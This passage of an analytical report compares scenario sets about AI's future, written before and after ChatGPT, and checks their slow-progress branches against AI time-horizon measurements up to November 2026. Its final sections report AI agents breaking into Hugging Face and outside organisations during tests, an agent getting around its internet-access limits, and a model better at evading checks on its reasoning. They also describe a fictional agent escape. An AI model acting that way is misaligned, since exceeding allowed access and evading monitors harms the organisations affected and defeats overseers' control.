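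AI capability is clearly a variable in two of the earlier sets, Takahashi's and the RSA's, and partly a variable in two others. The World Economic Forum's 2018 set combines it with the spread of technology, and Tegmark's scenarios differ in whether superintelligence exists, but only because of human choices or catastrophes. Capability is a variable in every set published after ChatGPT's release except Deloitte's.

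The counts of stall branches don't show whether they became more or less common after 2022. Only two of the seven earlier sets are clear enough to code, and one of those tentatively has a stall branch. Four of the eleven later sets have one. The rise in acceleration branches is just as doubtful, because four of the earlier sets give no usable information about speed. The only safe conclusion is that later writers describe speed much more clearly.

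Among scenarios clear enough to code, the share that passes the broad threshold barely changed, from 60% (12 of 20) before ChatGPT to 57% (25 of 44) after. The share of all scenarios that passes rises from 30% to 49%, but half of the earlier ones are too vague to code. The strict threshold is no better as evidence of a change, because eight of the ten earlier scenarios that pass it come from Tegmark's book.

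The dates have changed far more than the shares. No ordinary set published before ChatGPT clearly shows AI passing the broad threshold before 2050, the Millennium Project's horizon year. In 20 of the later scenarios, AI passes it by 2032.

### The same publishers before and after

Four of the seven earlier sets are about the future of work, while most of the later ones are about AI itself, so the two groups might differ only because different people wrote them. Two publishers released sets both before and after ChatGPT, and comparing each publisher's earlier and later sets gives a small test of this.

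The World Economic Forum published scenarios for 2030 in 2018 and again in 2026. The 2018 set had no separate variable for AI, while the 2026 set had an AI axis. In the slow-progress scenarios from 2018, machines barely affect most skilled jobs, but in those from 2026, AI can cut the time for some tasks by as much as 80%. Two of the four newer scenarios probably pass the broad threshold, and none of the eight older ones clearly does. Neither set includes a stall. The Forum's scenarios therefore fit the general pattern well.

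Kokotajlo's scenarios fit this pattern less well. Both "What 2026 looks like" and *AI 2027* end about five years after publication, so his horizon did not shrink. His published story did change, from a tentative continuation in which AI passes neither threshold to an acceleration in which it passes both. But his unfinished 2021 draft already had an AI takeover in 2027, so the biggest change was in what he was willing to publish. A scenario set is therefore only indirect evidence of what its writers expected.

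Both British sets were published after ChatGPT's release, so comparing them shows only what changed between 2023 and 2026. 2030 was seven years away when the first set was published and four years away when the second was, and the second set has one more scenario that passes the broad threshold.

### Why "slow" means more than it used to

Scenario writers define "slow progress" relative to the AI and the trend of their own time, so as AI improves, the same term comes to describe more capable systems. This baseline drift comes from changes in both the starting point and the trend.

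The British sets show the change in starting point. AI needs close supervision in AI Disappoints, the slow scenario of 2023. In Slow Burn, the slow scenario of 2026, it writes nearly all code, which is more than it can do even in the middling "Wild West" of 2023. Both slow scenarios describe 2030, but a college that teaches programming could keep most of its courses under AI Disappoints and would have to rewrite them under Slow Burn.

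The trend has also become steeper. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, the length of software task that AI can complete grew about threefold a year before 2024 and has grown about tenfold a year since. Over five years, that is a gain of about 240-fold at the older rate and 100,000-fold at the newer one. A scenario that followed the older rate would have been a continuation of the trend in a set written in 2023, but it would be a severe slowdown in one written at the end of 2026.

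The Government Office for Science says AI could manage four-minute tasks in March 2024, which implies that task length doubled every three months up to February 2026. The 2024 date is probably a mistake, because METR's figure of about four minutes is for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Measured from March 2023, task length doubled every four to five months on average.

A scenario's starting point can be out of date within months. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR soon estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, could with 80% reliability complete tasks that take a person about four hours.

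### Slow scenarios that AI had overtaken by November 2026

METR's time horizon makes it possible to check some of the slow scenarios. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI model completes in half of its attempts. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks were too short to measure time horizons above 16 hours reliably. On 20 November it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

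Faisal (2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours, and that this length still doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The next table compares the 40-hour figure and other evidence with the slow branches of nine scenario sets.

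| Slow branch | Written | AI at the end of the scenario | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steady scenarios (World Economic Forum) | 2018 | Does routine work, barely affects complex jobs (2030) | Overtaken in ability, perhaps not in use |
| AI-Fizzle (Aaronson and Barak) | April 2023 | Stalls fairly soon (no date) | Overtaken, if the stall should have begun by now |
| AI Disappoints (Government Office for Science) | 2023 | Not far beyond the AI of 2023 (2030) | Mostly overtaken |
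| The Bubble Bursts (Deloitte) | About 2024 | More impressive but not much more trustworthy (2027) | Open |
| A Bright Winter (Centre for Future Generations) | April 2025 | Levels off in late 2026; agents slightly more reliable (2029) | Wrong about 2026 |
| AI Stall (CIGI) | 2025 to 2026 | Barely more capable than at the start (2030) | Overtaken from a 2025 start, open from a 2026 start |
| Progress Stalls (OECD) | February 2026 | Four-hour software tasks (2030) | Overtaken on software |
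| Progress Slows (OECD) | February 2026 | Software tasks of two full days, or 48 hours (2030) | Nearly reached on software |
| Slow Burn (Government Office for Science) | June 2026 | Checkable tasks that take people days (2030) | Reached on task length, not clearly on reliability |
| Plateau (appliedAI Institute) | August 2026 | Little beyond the AI of 2026 (2029) | Too recent to judge |

AI has therefore nearly reached the level of software ability that Hobbs and colleagues expected in mid-2030 if progress slowed. If that ability doubles every 3.6 months, AI would reach their Progress Continues level, 24 full days, in early 2028. A stall could still begin next year, but it would leave AI at a much higher level than the stalls in any of these sets except the newest.

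### How far to trust the comparison

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

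METR estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, could handle tasks that take people about four minutes, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, could handle tasks that take an hour. The trend that scenario writers extended in 2024 and 2025 included this easier early progress, so anyone who counted doublings in those years probably overstated how fast AI was improving.

The measure also favours work that a computer can check. METR's update includes tasks that call for judgement, and AI did badly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed tests of AI models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The Government Office for Science described a similar mix of strength on checkable tasks and weakness in judgement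 in Slow Burn, but for 2030.

Results from inside companies are much less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for the software that serves the company's models. By this measure, the tasks that AI completes half the time are still only about two to four hours long, no longer than in the OECD's stall scenario.

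The two measures may be closer than they look. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam notes that METR times generally skilled programmers, and that an expert who already knows the field might work up to ten times as fast. At that speed, a 40-hour task would take about four hours, close to OpenAI's figure.

Naam finds a far larger gap at 80% reliability. After adjusting for vague instructions and faulty tools, he estimates that AI completes real tasks at that rate when they are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 at OpenAI, which is 41 and 33 times shorter than the benchmark results. His figures are a good reason not to treat METR's horizon as a measure of what a company can hand over to AI. They don't vindicate the older slow scenarios, though, because Hobbs and colleagues based their horizons on benchmark results, which should be compared with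 later benchmark results.

None of this shows that AI has passed the broad threshold. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. An Epoch researcher is a more demanding comparison than a typical person, so the result leaves some doubt about whether AI has passed the threshold. Still, scenarios without transformative AI have held up better than scenarios in which AI progress stalls.

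### Whether 2026 was an acceleration

After an 11-week investigation, METR estimated in a report published on 5 November that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the speedup to AI.

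In *AI 2027*, AI triples the pace of algorithmic progress by January 2027, which doubles the overall pace of progress. METR found nearly the same overall speed-up three months before that date. This roughly supports the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress is several months ahead of the scenario.

Naam, by contrast, calculates that *AI 2027* overstates by more than a hundredfold the length of real tasks that AI can complete, and that the gap is growing. Both conclusions could be right, because one is based on how fast benchmark scores rise and the other on how much work AI can finish unaided.

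The disagreement matters because the next step in the story is AI taking over research from people. Faster-rising scores will not lead to that if AI still fails at most long research tasks. Outsiders cannot settle the question from METR's report because Anthropic had the analysis of possible bottlenecks redacted. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration.

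### Pauses that developers chose

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that the company announced on 18 August that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic's models had also breached outside organisations during tests, and the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped its riskier training environments for several weeks.

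OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got around the limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that the company had announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

In the British set of June 2026, no developer holds back by choice. The Government Office for Science also assumed that neither regulation nor a public backlash had prevented the developments in any of the five scenarios.

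Among the 18 ordinary sets, the one from the Centre for Future Generations came closest to what happened. In its Diplomacy scenario, an AI agent escapes in September 2027, and the American president asks companies to pause new releases. The Centre was right that an agent's misconduct would trigger a pause, but it put the event more than a year too late and wrongly had the government start the pause. Its pause also lasts until mid-2028, while the pauses of August 2026 lasted weeks.

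The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is closer in another way, because the decision concerns one company's own model and its executives take part in it. In the story, OpenBrain then replaces its untrustworthy model with one whose reasoning people can read. In reality, OpenAI's November release, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the company's first public model to reach its "High" level for AI self-improvement. According to the system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading checks on its written reasoning in some tests.

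Pauses this short hardly affect how a branch is coded. With the length of the longest task AI can complete doubling every 3.6 months, a complete halt of two weeks would leave that length about 8% shorter than it would otherwise have been, and a halt of a full year would leave it at a tenth.

A longer, shared slowdown is no longer a far-fetched subject for a scenario. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for all the leading laboratories to slow down voluntarily. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express. *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues published on 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began, depicts a delay that the American and Chinese governments impose by agreement. None of the 23 coded works has a scenario in which rival companies agree among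 themselves to slow down.
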